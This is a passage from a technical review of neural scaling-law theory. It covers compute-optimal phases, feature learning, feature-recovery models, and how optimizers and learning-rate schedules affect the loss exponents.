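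The other candidate is the point where the distorted-features term equals the floor, at t = N^α. The loss there is C^(-α/(1+α)), which is always worse when β is above 1. This is because, with t = C/N, the distorted-features term falls as N^(-1/α) at fixed compute, so while it dominates, a larger model trained for fewer steps always does better. Paquette and colleagues find that in every phase where this term appears, compute is better used for extra parameters than for learning the distorted features.

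For instance, with α = 2 and β = 1.4, the best loss falls as C^(-0.74) and the best model size grows as C^(0.47). If every model were trained to its loss floor, the loss would fall only as C^(-0.67), with model size growing as C^(0.33).

In Phase III, SGD noise comes to outweigh the aligned features' contribution to the loss. The noise and the distorted features contribute equally at t ~ N, so compute should be split evenly between model size and training time. Neither the loss exponent nor the optimal-size exponent depends on β. With α = 1.25, the loss falls as C^(-0.6) for every β above 1.2, and raising β further, which makes the target easier, changes only the constant. Since the limit comes from the training algorithm, a different optimizer could change these exponents. Small simulations can miss Phase III because the noise takes time to outweigh the aligned features, and until then the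 balance looks like that of Phase II.

### When the eigenvalues decay too slowly

*4+3 Phases* describes four phases and three extra subphases, most of them where α is below 1. There, the sum of the eigenvalues grows without limit as latent coordinates are added. The number of coordinates therefore has to stay proportional to N, and the learning rate has to shrink as N^(-(1-α)) to keep training stable.

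For hard tasks (Phase Ib), learning N modes at a constant learning rate would take N^α steps, but the shrinking learning rate increases this to N. Model size and training time should then both grow as C^(1/2), and the loss falls as C^(-αβ/2).

For targets with β above 1 and α between 1/2 and 1 (Phase IV), the SGD noise matters again. If α is above about 0.59 (Phase IVa), the noise meets the capacity floor, which again gives N ~ C^(1/2). If α is below about 0.59 (Phase IVb), the noise is so strong that the compute-optimal model is larger still, partly because a larger model has to use a smaller learning rate. The division between IVa and IVb disappears when the learning rate is tuned for each compute budget. In Phases I to III, by contrast, the best learning rate is the largest stable one. For α below 1/2 and β above 1 (Phase Ic), Paquette and colleagues expect the noise to become irrelevant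 again but cannot prove it.

Bordelon and colleagues consider only Phases I to III relevant for kernels of finite variance, which is the same condition as α above 1.

### Whether two terms are enough

Hoffmann and colleagues used the empirical two-term formula to find the best size for language models. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan's 2022 analysis of SGD and *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also use it. Paquette and colleagues say the exponents in these two theoretical papers match their own only in Phase Ia, because the formula leaves out the distorted features and the SGD noise.

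The size of the error depends on the task. For β above 1, the two remaining terms are t^(-β) and N^(-α), and balancing them gives a loss of C^(-αβ/(α+β)). With α = 2 and β = 1.4, this is C^(-0.82), while the correct loss is C^(-0.74). With α = 1.4 and β = 2, which is well inside Phase III, the formula again gives C^(-0.82), but the correct loss is C^(-0.64). The two-term formula therefore overestimates how fast the loss falls with compute in both cases. In the second case, it also gives models that are too large, with N ~ C^(0.59) instead of C^(1/2).

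Bordelon and colleagues answer that only the two bottleneck terms matter, since real tasks are mostly hard. Their animate-versus-inanimate image task is well inside Phase I, where the formulas would give a model size that scales as C^(1/3) and a loss that scales as C^(-0.05).

The claim that real tasks are hard preserves the two-term formula but removes much of the support for a universal equal split, at least in the lazy regime. Paquette and colleagues point out that N ~ C^(1/2) holds in Phases Ib, III and IVa whatever the values of α and β, and suggest that this may be a universal law that explains the equal scaling Hoffmann and colleagues found. But if real tasks are hard and α is above 1, they belong to Phase Ia, where the exponent is 1/(1+α) and always below 1/2.

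### What Lin and colleagues prove

Lin and colleagues study nearly the same model, but with noisy labels and a learning rate that halves at regular intervals. They start by asking why the empirical scaling law lacks the variance term found in textbook bounds on the test loss. This term measures how much the trained model depends on its particular training examples, and it usually grows with the number of parameters.

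For random-teacher targets, they prove that the loss above the noise level is

N^(-(α-1)) + t^(-(1-1/α))

up to constants and logarithms of t. The upper and lower bounds match, and they hold for every finite N and t with high probability over the random features. This is a stronger kind of result than the asymptotic formulas for the deterministic equivalent, although it covers a narrower range of tasks.

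Lin and colleagues explain the missing variance by noting that SGD has only had time to learn about t^(1/α) modes. Label noise adds an error of about 1/t for each learned mode and very little for modes that are barely learned, so extra parameters do not increase the variance once N exceeds t^(1/α). The total variance is at most about t^(-(1-1/α)), which is no larger in order than the error already present. Lin and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in language models, which usually see their training data only once or a few times. They cite Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that the simple scaling law fails when models reuse the same data for up to seven passes. This finding is consistent with the explanation but does not isolate variance as the cause.

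The upper and lower bounds also match for other targets when β is below 1, but a gap remains between them when β is above 1. The criticism of the two-term formula is therefore partly about scope, since Lin and colleagues do not claim to have settled the cases where the additional terms matter.

Label noise also divides Phase I in two. For β up to 1 - 1/α, the best model size grows as C^(1/(1+α)), as in the noiseless case, up to logarithmic factors. For β between 1 - 1/α and 1, the noise would outweigh the remaining error in fitting the target unless longer runs use a smaller learning rate. With the best learning rate, the best model size grows as C^(1/(αβ+2)), and the loss above the noise level falls as C^(-αβ/(αβ+2)). In the worked example with α = 1.25 and β = 0.4, which is in this second range, label noise lowers the model-size exponent from 0.44 to 0.40 and the loss exponent from 0.22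 to 0.20.

Paquette and colleagues remark that label noise leaves their exponents unchanged until it becomes the limiting factor, after which more compute doesn't help. This limit arises because noisy labels keep disturbing the weights when the learning rate is constant. A decaying rate averages the disturbances out.

In simulations, Lin and colleagues fitted the two-term formula to the average loss over 1,000 random draws of the target and the features. For α = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, against predictions of 0.50 and 0.33. For α = 2, they were 1.07 and 0.49, against 1.0 and 0.5.

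### Fitted exponents that keep drifting

To test their predictions, Paquette and colleagues trained toy models of 13 sizes, from 200 to 12,800 parameters, and fitted the results with two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used on language models. At each compute budget, one method picks the model with the lowest loss, and the other fits a parabola to log loss as a function of log model size and takes its minimum.

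On the boundary between Phases II and III, at α = 1.4, the best loss fell with a measured exponent of 0.648, close to the predicted 0.643. The exponent for the best model size was 0.508 by one method and 0.525 by the other, and the theory predicts 0.5. Across 32 combinations of α and β, the loss exponents agreed well with the theory, and the model-size exponents agreed somewhat less well.

The fitted exponent for model size depends heavily on the range of compute used in the fit. In one case on the line α = 1, where the predicted exponent is again 0.5, the fit gave 0.51 for budgets between 10^6 and 10^8 operations. Narrowing the range to 2 × 10^6 through 5 × 10^7 raised it to 0.58. A model-size exponent from a real training study, with fewer and noisier runs, could easily be off by as much.

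Some of the error would remain even with perfect measurements. To show this, they solved the Volterra equation numerically, which removes the randomness of the batches and the features, and measured the exponents in a narrow window that moved from small to large budgets. The loss exponent fell from 0.440 to 0.413, and the exponent for model size rose from 0.450 to 0.575. A single fit to the whole range gave 0.42 and 0.52 and did not show that either was changing.

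The drift arises because the loss is a sum of power laws, which does not itself follow a power law until one term dominates. Near a phase boundary, this takes extremely long. If two terms have time exponents that differ by only 0.05, training time must grow by a factor of 10^20 for their ratio to change by a factor of ten. This has little effect on the loss exponent, since both terms have nearly the same slope, but it can have a larger effect on the best model size. At the boundary between Phases IVa and IVb, for a target with β of about 1.7, the model-size exponent given by the formulas jumps from 0.50 to 0.58. Paquette and colleagues found that the exponents near this boundary approach their final values only over enormous ranges.

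With one day of computing on an Nvidia A100 GPU, they reached model sizes at which the exponents were still changing. They call this a potential warning for scaling laws fitted to experiments. They estimate that about 1,000 parameters are enough to get the loss exponent to within 0.05, but close agreement in Phase IV would have required larger models than they could simulate.

A small error in an exponent causes a larger prediction error the further one extrapolates. Suppose someone measured the exponents at the low end of the moving window and extrapolated over a further factor of 1,000 in compute, but the values from the high end applied throughout that range. The actual loss would be about 20 percent higher than predicted, and the recommended model would be too small by a factor of about 2.4. In the toy model, the four-term formula with its constants predicts the size and direction of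 such drifts in the exponents, but those constants are unknown for a real network.

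## A two-layer linear network that learns its features

Networks that learn features improve faster than the lazy theory predicts. Bordelon and colleagues saw this gap in their experiments, and Nikhil Vyas and colleagues had reported it in 2022. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and colleagues also train the features of the random-feature model and work out how the exponents change.

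### A feature matrix that also trains

The output of the model is

f(x) = (1/N) w · A ψ(x)

The vector ψ(x) lists the eigenmodes of the kernel of an infinitely wide network before training. An initially random matrix A mixes them into N features, and w holds the weights on those features. In the random-feature model only w trains, but here both A and w train by SGD on squared error. γ, which stood for a ridge penalty and a learning rate in earlier sections, now sets how fast A moves. At γ = 0, A stays fixed and the model reduces to the lazy random-feature model.

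If A could move freely, a single feature could turn to match the target, so even a model with N = 1 would fit perfectly and there would be no scaling law in N. To prevent this, Bordelon and colleagues multiply each update of A by (1/N) A(0)ᵀA(0), where A(0) is the starting matrix. This keeps the features within the span of the original N. They can stretch, shrink and recombine, but the model cannot fit any part of the target outside that span.

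An equivalent model can be built without a projection by freezing A(0), placing after it a trainable N × N matrix that starts as the identity, and training this matrix and w by ordinary gradient descent.

The output now depends on products of trainable weights, so the training equations are nonlinear and the resolvent no longer solves them. Bordelon and colleagues instead use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the random matrices with averaged equations for a typical run. The predicted loss curves matched the average of 32 random runs well in simulations of one easy task (β = 1.2) and one hard task (β = 0.4).

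### The new time exponent

The exponent itself follows from a simpler argument. Suppose that N and the batch size are both very large, and write v_k for the gap between the target coefficient c_k and the model's current value. With very small steps, the gaps obey

dv/dt = -[(1/N) AᵀA + (γ/N) |w|²] Λ v

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues λ_k. The first term in the brackets comes from training w and the second from training A. In the lazy case the brackets contain only the identity, and each mode decays as exp(-λ_k t), as before.

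With γ above zero, the second term multiplies every eigenvalue by a common factor that grows with |w|². The weights grow according to

d(|w|²/N)/dt = 2 Σ λ_k (c_k - v_k) v_k

Most of this sum comes from the modes the model is currently learning, because v_k is near zero for modes it has already learned and c_k - v_k is near zero for modes it has barely started to learn. The sum is of the same order as the loss, so the kernel grows at a rate proportional to the loss.

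If the loss falls as t^(-χ) with χ below 1, the kernel grows as t^(1-χ). Adding up this growth over time, mode k decays as exp(-λ_k t^(2-χ)), again up to constants. The model then behaves like a lazy one that has trained for a time t^(2-χ), and its loss is t^(-β(2-χ)). The two expressions for the loss agree only if

χ = β(2 - χ), so χ = 2β/(1+β)

Bordelon and colleagues also reach this value by successive approximation. Calculating the kernel's growth from the lazy loss curve gives an exponent of β(2-β). This is too high, because the kernel grows more slowly when the loss falls faster. Repeating the calculation with each new loss curve corrects the estimate, and the exponents converge. For β = 0.4, the successive values are 0.40, 0.64, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.57, and the limit is 0.571.

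For β above 1, the loss falls fast enough that the kernel levels off at a finite size, and the loss again falls as t^(-β), with a smaller constant. For a hard task, the sum of the c_k² diverges, so the weights must keep growing to represent the target. The exponent nearly doubles when β is close to zero, and the gain disappears as β approaches 1.

In the worked example, with α = 1.25 and β = 0.4, the time exponent rises from 0.40 in the lazy case to 0.57 with feature learning. With all constants set to 1, the loss after 10,000 units of time is about 0.005 instead of 0.025, because the model has learned about 37,000 modes instead of 1,600. Halving the loss requires training for about 3.4 times as long, compared with 5.7 times in the lazy case.

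Changing γ changes when the new exponent appears, but not the exponent itself. Bordelon and colleagues estimate that the curve bends at a time of about γ^(-1/(1-χ)). This looks too late, since it ignores the effect of γ on the constant in front of the kernel's growth. Before the bend, the loss still falls as it does in the lazy regime, so the kernel has grown by about γt^(1-β). This growth becomes important at a time of γ^(-1/(1-β)). For β = 0.4 and γ = 0.01, the first estimate is about 46,000 and the second is about 2,200.

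There is a more serious complication. A common factor on all the eigenvalues has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so a lazy model whose learning rate rose as t^(1-χ) would follow the same curve. With steps of a fixed size, training becomes unstable once the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue exceeds a certain limit. In the worked example the kernel grows about 50-fold over 10,000 units of time, so the initial learning rate has to be far enough below the limit to leave room for that growth. A network that starts near the limit can gain little in this way. (The first term in the brackets also develops one strong direction that points toward the target, which a higher learning rate would not reproduce, but Bordelon and colleagues argue that it doesn't affect the exponent.)

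### A larger share of compute for model size

On hard tasks, feature learning speeds up every part of the loss that decays with time. It multiplies the time exponents of the main term and the terms for distorted features and SGD noise by 2/(1+β). The capacity floor stays at N^(-αβ) because the span of the features is fixed. If the model trains repeatedly on P examples, the final loss still scales as P^(-αβ), as it does in the lazy regime.

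The best split of compute again balances the main term against the floor. Setting t^(-χ) equal to N^(-αβ) gives t = N^(α(1+β)/2), and substituting this into C = Nt gives the exponents.

| | Lazy | With feature learning | Example, lazy | Example, with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss over time | t^(-β) | t^(-2β/(1+β)) | t^(-0.40) | t^(-0.57) |
| Best model size N | C^(1/(1+α)) | C^(2/(2+α(1+β))) | C^0.44 | C^0.53 |
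| Best training time t | C^(α/(1+α)) | C^(α(1+β)/(2+α(1+β))) | C^0.56 | C^0.47 |
| Lowest loss | C^(-αβ/(1+α)) | C^(-2αβ/(2+α(1+β))) | C^(-0.222) | C^(-0.267) |

With ten times as much compute, the best model is now about 3.4 times as large and trains for about 2.9 times as long. In the lazy case it was 2.8 times as large and trained for 3.6 times as long, so model size now grows faster than training time, rather than slower. Halving the loss takes about 13 times as much compute, compared with 23 times in the lazy case.

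The shift toward larger models occurs on all hard tasks, but model size gets the larger share of added compute only if α(1+β) is below 2. With α = 2 and β = 0.075, roughly the values for the animate-versus-inanimate image task, the best model size grows as C^0.48 instead of C^0.33, and the loss falls as C^(-0.07) instead of C^(-0.05). For easy and super-easy tasks, the compute-optimal exponents do not change.

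The compute scaling here assumes that each training step takes N operations. This makes sense if N is the number of parameters in the nonlinear network that the model represents, since such a network has one sensitivity per parameter. The equivalent linear network has an extra N × N matrix to train. If the compute count included every entry of this matrix, the loss in the example would fall only as C^(-0.17), more slowly than with lazy training.

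The second concerns the number of training examples. In the worked example, the best training time grows as N^0.875, so the model has to learn roughly N modes in fewer than N steps. Since P examples provide information about only roughly P modes, one example per step is not enough. This matters little in practice because, ignoring constants, a batch of 32 examples is enough for up to a trillion features.

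### Tests on nonlinear networks

Nothing guarantees that a nonlinear network follows the exponent of a linear one. Bordelon and colleagues first tested it where they could set α and β themselves. They trained fully connected networks with four layers, 512 neurons wide, on functions of an angle θ. The target was a sum of cosines, cos(kθ), with amplitudes k^(-q), and the activation was ReLU raised to a power p. The initial kernel then has eigenvalues that fall as k^(-2p), so

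α = 2p and β = (2q - 1)/(2p)

The difficulty of the task therefore depends on both the target and the network. For a plain ReLU network, a target with q = 1.25 has β = 0.75 and a predicted time exponent of 0.86. Squaring the ReLU lowers β to 0.375 and the predicted exponent to 0.55. The same function is harder to learn with the smoother network because its kernel gives less weight to fast oscillations.

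The predicted exponent closely matched the measured loss curves across the targets and activations tested, including for easy tasks, where feature learning left the slope unchanged. The loss of a two-layer linear network without the projection also followed t^(-2β/(1+β)) on a hard task. In that experiment, |w|² grew as the self-consistent argument predicts, more slowly than in the first approximation.

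Image tests need far more data because each example should appear only once. For digits, Bordelon and colleagues used an image-generating model to expand MNIST into MNIST-1M. The spectrum of the initial kernel gave β = 0.3, so feature learning should raise the exponent from 0.30 to about 0.46. A small convolutional network matched the new exponent well.

They also trained a deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of the CIFAR-10 photograph dataset. With β at about 0.075, the predicted exponent rises from 0.075 to 0.14. The loss followed this prediction at first and later fell faster, especially with strong feature learning. The model therefore explains some of the gap between lazy and practical networks on this task, but something else speeds up later training.

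They also made a first test on text, with a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that learned to predict the next word. Its exponent with feature learning was roughly twice the lazy one. This is weaker evidence than the image tests, because they obtained β by fitting the lazy loss curve and not from a spectrum. The comparison also used the first approximation, β(2-β), and the agreement was only moderate and limited to early training. (For small β the choice of formula hardly matters: at β = 0.1, the two give 0.19 and 0.18.)

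Independent measurements show that kernels also grow in other networks. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, tracked the NTK of small image networks and found that the sum of its eigenvalues rose throughout training. They used a different loss and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, so the growth is not limited to squared error and plain SGD. But the effective number of eigenmodes fell during much of training. Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same factor would leave that number unchanged, so the kernel also changed shape.

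Nikolaou and colleagues also found that feature learning fades as networks get wider. In their setups, it faded at less than a tenth of the width of typical large language models. Their networks used a standard initialization, under which very wide networks become lazy. Bordelon and colleagues instead scaled the weights of their fully connected networks so that the amount of feature learning does not depend on width. The improved exponent may therefore not appear in a scaling study that widens a network without adjusting the initialization and learning rate.

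### How hard real tasks are

The exponent improves only if β is below 1, and the direct evidence that it is comes from images. Bordelon and colleagues measured two spectra, and in both, β was far below 1. As further evidence, they cite the kernel spectra of Bahri and colleagues and a 2022 study by Alexander Wei and colleagues.

The loss curves give indirect evidence. In the model, a large network's loss falls more slowly than 1/t only if the task is hard, whether or not the network is lazy. Exponents as low as those Kaplan and colleagues found for language would therefore imply a very small β. This inference assumes that the model applies to language, and measuring a spectrum would be a more direct test.

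As the circle experiments show, a different architecture could make a hard task easy. Since 2β/(1+β) rises with β, the model predicts that if one architecture learns faster than another in the lazy regime, it also learns faster with feature learning. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that researchers could therefore compare architectures in the lazy regime with little compute, but they say the prediction needs more testing.

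They note that the theory covers only squared error and plain SGD, while most modern networks use adaptive optimizers and cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities. The learned features are also limited to the span of the initial ones, meaning linear combinations of them. The researchers suggest that letting the features move outside that span, or giving A different training dynamics, might help explain the faster learning on CIFAR-5M.

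### Networks that recover new features

Several solvable models from 2025 and 2026 describe networks that learn their features from examples instead of starting with them. In each model, the target is a sum of hidden features whose strengths fall as i^(-b), where i is the rank of the feature. The inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so their spectrum contains no information about the directions of the features.

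With n examples, random error hides any feature weaker than about 1/√n, so recovering feature i takes about i^(2b) examples. The network has then found the first n^(1/(2b)) features. What remains is the sum of i^(-2b) over the rest, which gives, for b above 1/2,

L(n) ~ n^(-(1 - 1/(2b)))

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove a law of this kind for a nonlinear network with two layers. A teacher network with many neurons, all pointing in perpendicular directions, generates the answers, and a student network with m neurons learns from fresh examples. They choose an activation that gives a student neuron almost no signal until it already points roughly toward a teacher neuron. In the simplest case, the squared overlap u between the two obeys

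du/dt ≈ 8au²

where a is the strength of the teacher neuron. The solution, u = 1/(1/u_0 - 8at), hardly moves for most of the time and then shoots up near t = 1/(8au_0), so the student finds each teacher neuron suddenly. Once it has fitted one, that neuron no longer contributes to the error, and the remaining student neurons can find others. Much of the proof consists of showing that the neurons barely disturb one another along the way.

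At a fixed learning rate, the student finds teacher neuron p after a time proportional to p^b, and m student neurons can find about m teacher neurons. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is then

t^(-(2b-1)/b) + m^(-(2b-1))

so the best width grows as C^(1/(1+b)) and the loss falls as C^(-(2b-1)/(1+b)). These are the formulas for a hard task in the lazy regime, with α = b and αβ = 2b - 1. For b = 0.8, the predicted loss exponent is 1/3, and the simulated slope was close to it but slightly steeper. The simulation used exact gradients, so it did not test the effect of random batches.

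A fixed learning rate understates the number of examples needed, because finding weaker neurons requires smaller steps. If the learning rate is as large as the weakest neuron of interest allows, neuron p takes about p^(2b) examples to learn, and the loss follows the common law for L(n) above. Ren and colleagues note that this loss exponent is the same as in linear models trained by SGD. For example, Lin and colleagues proved a data exponent of 1 - 1/α for random-teacher targets, which is the same exponent when α = 2b.

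*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the weights that minimize the loss on n noisy examples plus a penalty on large weights, without modeling the training process. Its simplest case is a diagonal network, f(x) = Σ a_i w_i x_i, with constant factors left out. This network can represent only linear functions, but penalizing the squares of a_i and w_i amounts to penalizing the absolute value of their product. This is the LASSO, a standard statistical method that keeps a few large coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

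In the model of Maloney and colleagues, ridge regression on inputs with a flat spectrum gave no scaling law. With the same kind of inputs, the diagonal network follows the law for L(n) above, up to logarithmic factors, while n is far below the number of coordinates. This power law comes entirely from the target, and for b = 1 the loss falls as n^(-1/2).

Defilippis and colleagues find the same exponent for a network with quadratic activations, with n/d in place of n, where d is the input dimension. With the best penalty, both networks achieve the best rate possible for any method. If the penalty is too small, the network begins to fit the noise. For the quadratic network with b = 1, the error from fitting noise starts to dominate when n/d is only about d^(4/9). Their derivation uses equations outside the range where they have been proved, though simulations agree with it closely.

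They say that Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, 2025) obtained one of the same exponents for quadratic networks trained by a particular form of SGD, without noise or a penalty.

All of these networks are shallow. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, May 2026) studies a target that favors deeper networks. The target's first layer computes hidden features, each a random polynomial of degree q in the inputs. The second layer squares these features and adds them up, giving the i-th feature a weight of size i^(-b), and a final function converts the sum into the answer. The target has degree 2q or more in the inputs, but a learner that finds the hidden features first only has to deal with degree q.

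Their algorithm works one layer at a time. It expands each input into all its polynomial terms of degree q, about d^q of them, and averages a matrix built from products of these terms, weighted by the answers. The hidden features appear as eigenvectors of this matrix. Feature i has eigenvalue about i^(-b), and the noise is about √(d^q/n), so the feature stands out from the noise once n exceeds d^q i^(2b). Wortsman Zurich and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough and that the algorithm fails with substantially fewer. The loss then follows the same law, with n/d^q in place of n.

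A fixed kernel with no preferred directions needs more than d^(2q) examples for the same target. For d = 100 and q = 2, that is roughly 100 million examples, while the layered method needs 10,000 to begin finding features.

The algorithm is given the structure of the target in advance and is not gradient descent, although Wortsman Zurich and colleagues point to earlier work that suggests a connection between the two. For b above 1/2, the proof of the loss exponent covers only a linear final function. The result concerns the number of examples, so it gives no rule for dividing compute between model size and training time.

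In these models, the network's main advantage over a fixed kernel is that it needs fewer examples before it starts to improve. After that, a linear model could have the same exponent if its kernel already ranked the right features in the right order. Forecasting with b is difficult because it describes features the network has yet to find. Researchers can measure α and β on an untrained network, but none of these models provides a similar way to measure b for a real task.

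## Changing the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule

Plain gradient descent takes about k^α steps to learn mode k, so the loss falls as t^(-β). If a better algorithm speeds up every mode by the same factor, only the constant in front of the power law changes, and the algorithm saves the same share of compute at every scale. If it speeds up modes with small eigenvalues more than the others, the exponent changes too. For example, an algorithm that learns mode k after k^(α/q) steps, with q > 1, has learned t^(q/α) modes after t steps. Its loss falls as t^(-qβ), and the share of compute it saves grows with scale.

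With fixed features, the gain is limited. Since P examples reveal only about P modes, no one-pass method with a fixed batch size can learn N modes in many fewer than N steps. SGD takes N^α steps. Reducing this to N on a hard task would raise the compute exponent from αβ/(1+α) to αβ/2, or from 0.222 to 0.25 in the worked example with α = 1.25 and β = 0.4.

### Momentum with a growing memory

An optimizer with momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, in which older gradients gradually fade, and moves the weights along it. The total usually keeps 90 percent of its value at each step, so it effectively covers about the last ten gradients. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) shows that momentum of this kind has the same exponents as SGD in the random-feature model. It acts like a higher learning rate, which speeds up all modes equally.

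Their alternative, dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration (DANA), lets the memory grow. With g_t for the gradient on the current batch and θ_t for the weights, the update is

y_t = (1 - δ/(1+t)) y_(t-1) + g_t

θ_(t+1) = θ_t - η g_t - η_2(t) y_t

The total y_t now covers a fixed fraction of the run so far, so a tiny slope that always points the same way keeps adding up. For a mode with eigenvalue λ, this total grows in proportion to λt, and the weight moves by about η_2 λ t² in t steps. SGD would move it by about ηλt. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the four-term loss formula for SGD still holds if an effective time τ replaces ηt. Up to constants,

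τ(t) = ηt + (∫ √η_2(s) ds)²

where the integral runs from 0 to t. The proof uses the deterministic equivalent and a simplified set of differential equations.

A long memory also collects batch noise, which limits η_2. The largest stable constant value is about 1/N, which gives τ ≈ t + t²/N, so momentum has no visible effect before step N. But after t steps SGD has only reached about t^(1/α) modes. Putting this number in place of N gives η_2 ~ t^(-1/α), and the effective time becomes t^(2-1/α). The loss then falls as

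t^(-β(2-1/α))

Strictly, the theorem covers only values of η_2 that decay slightly faster than t^(-1/α), but in numerical sweeps the limiting rate itself worked best.

| Method | Steps to learn N modes | α = 1.25 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without fixed momentum | N^α | N^1.25 | N^2 |
| DANA with constant η_2 | N^((α+1)/2) | N^1.13 | N^1.5 |
| DANA with decaying η_2 | N^(α²/(2α-1)) | N^1.04 | N^1.33 |
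| Limit from one example per step | N | N | N |

In the worked example, decaying DANA raises the time exponent from 0.40 to 0.48 and the compute exponent from 0.222 to 0.245, so halving the loss takes about 17 times as much compute instead of 23. Ferbach and colleagues simulated random-feature models with up to 12,800 parameters, and in one series of tasks the measured compute exponents came within 0.09 of the predictions. This agreement supports the general pattern but is too coarse to confirm a gain of only 0.023 in the compute exponent.

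Decaying DANA improves on SGD whenever α is above 1 and SGD has not yet reached its loss floor. For α below 1, nobody knows whether any method of this kind can do better.

The speedup from decaying DANA can also change when it is best to stop training. Under SGD, using compute to learn the distorted features is never optimal. With decaying DANA, it becomes optimal for easy tasks once α exceeds about 2.6, and the best strategy is then to train until the loss reaches its floor.

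Choosing the decay rate of η_2 requires knowing α. When α is unknown, Ferbach and colleagues recommend trying several rates and using the slowest decay at which training still converges. Paquette and colleagues suggest that one setting could suit a whole network, because their theorem on nonlinear random features shows that a random layer preserves α.

### Preconditioning

A preconditioner rescales the gradient so that directions with small eigenvalues get larger steps. Dividing by the eigenvalue, as the natural gradient does, makes all modes learn at the same rate. Dividing by the square root of the eigenvalue reduces the time to learn mode k from k^α to k^(α/2).

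In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) compared such methods on random ReLU features. They trained models with up to 5,000 features for 2,000 steps, using the whole training set at every step, and fitted the loss as a power of N. For the natural gradient, they computed the end point directly instead of training step by step. The square-root method stands in for Muon, a recent optimizer that evens out update strength across directions, and the diagonal method stands in for AdamW, the common variant of Adam.

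| Method | Fitted exponent in N, α = 1.25 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Diagonal rescaling | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Square root | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Natural gradient | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

All four methods in Ramani and Jain's experiment converge to the same least-squares solution, so with enough steps they would all have the same exponent in N. The experiment therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the optimizer changes the asymptotic relationship between model size and loss. Gradient descent had not yet converged. With α = 2 and 5,000 features, its loss was still about 86 percent above that of the least-squares solution.

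The k^α rule implies that 2,000 steps are enough for only about 45 modes when α = 2, and the fits start at 200 features. Most of the added features therefore did not help gradient descent, and its loss curve was flattening toward a plateau. A straight line on a log-log plot fits such a curve badly, and at α = 3 it accounts for only a quarter of the variation. In an appendix, Ramani and Jain describe the results as exponents for a finite training budget.

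The gain in training time can still change the compute-optimal exponent. With exact gradients, the square-root method has q = 2, so the loss falls as t^(-2β). How much of this gain remains in one-pass training is an open question, because a preconditioner also amplifies batch noise in the modes it speeds up. Training on the full dataset at every step avoids this noise.

### What a learning-rate schedule can change

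The learning rate scales every mode's progress by the same factor, so no schedule can speed up the late modes relative to the early ones. The schedule can still control noise, especially label noise.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derive the whole loss curve for any schedule. They measure training by the sum of all learning rates so far, τ, instead of the number of steps. At a fixed batch size and with label noise of variance σ², the loss above the noise level is, up to constant factors,

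N^(-αβ) + (1+τ)^(-β) + ∫ K(τ-z) [(1+z)^(-β) + σ²] η(z) dz

where the integral runs from 0 to τ and K(u) = (1+u)^(-(2-1/α)). The first two terms are the floor and the unlearned part of the target. The integral adds up the noise from every earlier moment. Noise enters in proportion to the learning rate at the time, and K describes how it fades as training continues, with the same exponent as the SGD-noise term in the model without label noise.

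With a constant learning rate η, fresh noise keeps the loss above a level proportional to ησ². A lower η reduces this level but slows learning. For a run of T steps, the best constant rate is η ~ T^(-β/(1+β)), and the loss falls as the same power of T. A schedule that starts high and ends low avoids this tradeoff, because the model learns quickly at first and the early noise then has time to fade.

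Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, look for the best schedule of any shape. Both papers find the same dividing line, β = 1 - 1/α, that Lin and colleagues found for noisy labels. (They call tasks below it hard and tasks above it easy, but this line is lower than the usual one at β = 1.)

| Schedule | Loss exponent in T, β below 1 - 1/α | Loss exponent in T, β above 1 - 1/α |
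|---|---|---|
| Best constant rate | β/(1+β) | β/(1+β) |
| Exponential decay | β, with a logarithmic penalty | αβ/(1+αβ), with a logarithmic penalty |
| Constant rate, then decay | β | αβ/(1+αβ), with a smaller logarithmic penalty |
| Best schedule | β | αβ/(1+αβ) |

The gain is largest on the dividing line, where the exponent grows by a factor of 2 - 1/α. In the worked example, the exponent rises from 0.29 to 0.33. For the animate-versus-inanimate image task, with α about 2 and β about 0.075, it only rises from 0.070 to 0.075.

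Bordelon and Mori derive the best schedule from a simple principle: each step should contribute the same amount of noise to the final loss. Late noise has less time to fade, so the learning rate has to fall toward the end. For β above 1 - 1/α this gives

η(t) ~ T^(-(1-α/(αβ+1))) (1 - t/T)^(2α-1)

The peak rate must therefore be lower in longer runs. The exact shape matters less, because any profile that falls to zero faster than (1 - t/T)^(α-1) achieves the same exponent if its peak scales correctly.

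For β below 1 - 1/α, the ideal peak learning rate would grow with T, but raising it that way would make training unstable. The best schedule stays at the highest stable rate and decays only near the end, over a fraction of the run that shrinks as T^(-(α-αβ-1)/(2α-1)). For the image task, this fraction would be about seven times smaller in a run 1,000 times as long. This schedule closely resembles warmup-stable-decay, which has a long constant phase and which the developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used for their language models.

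The gain depends on knowing when training will end. Bordelon and Mori also tried schedules of the form t^(-δ), which do not depend on the length of training, and found that even the best of them has the same exponent as a constant learning rate.

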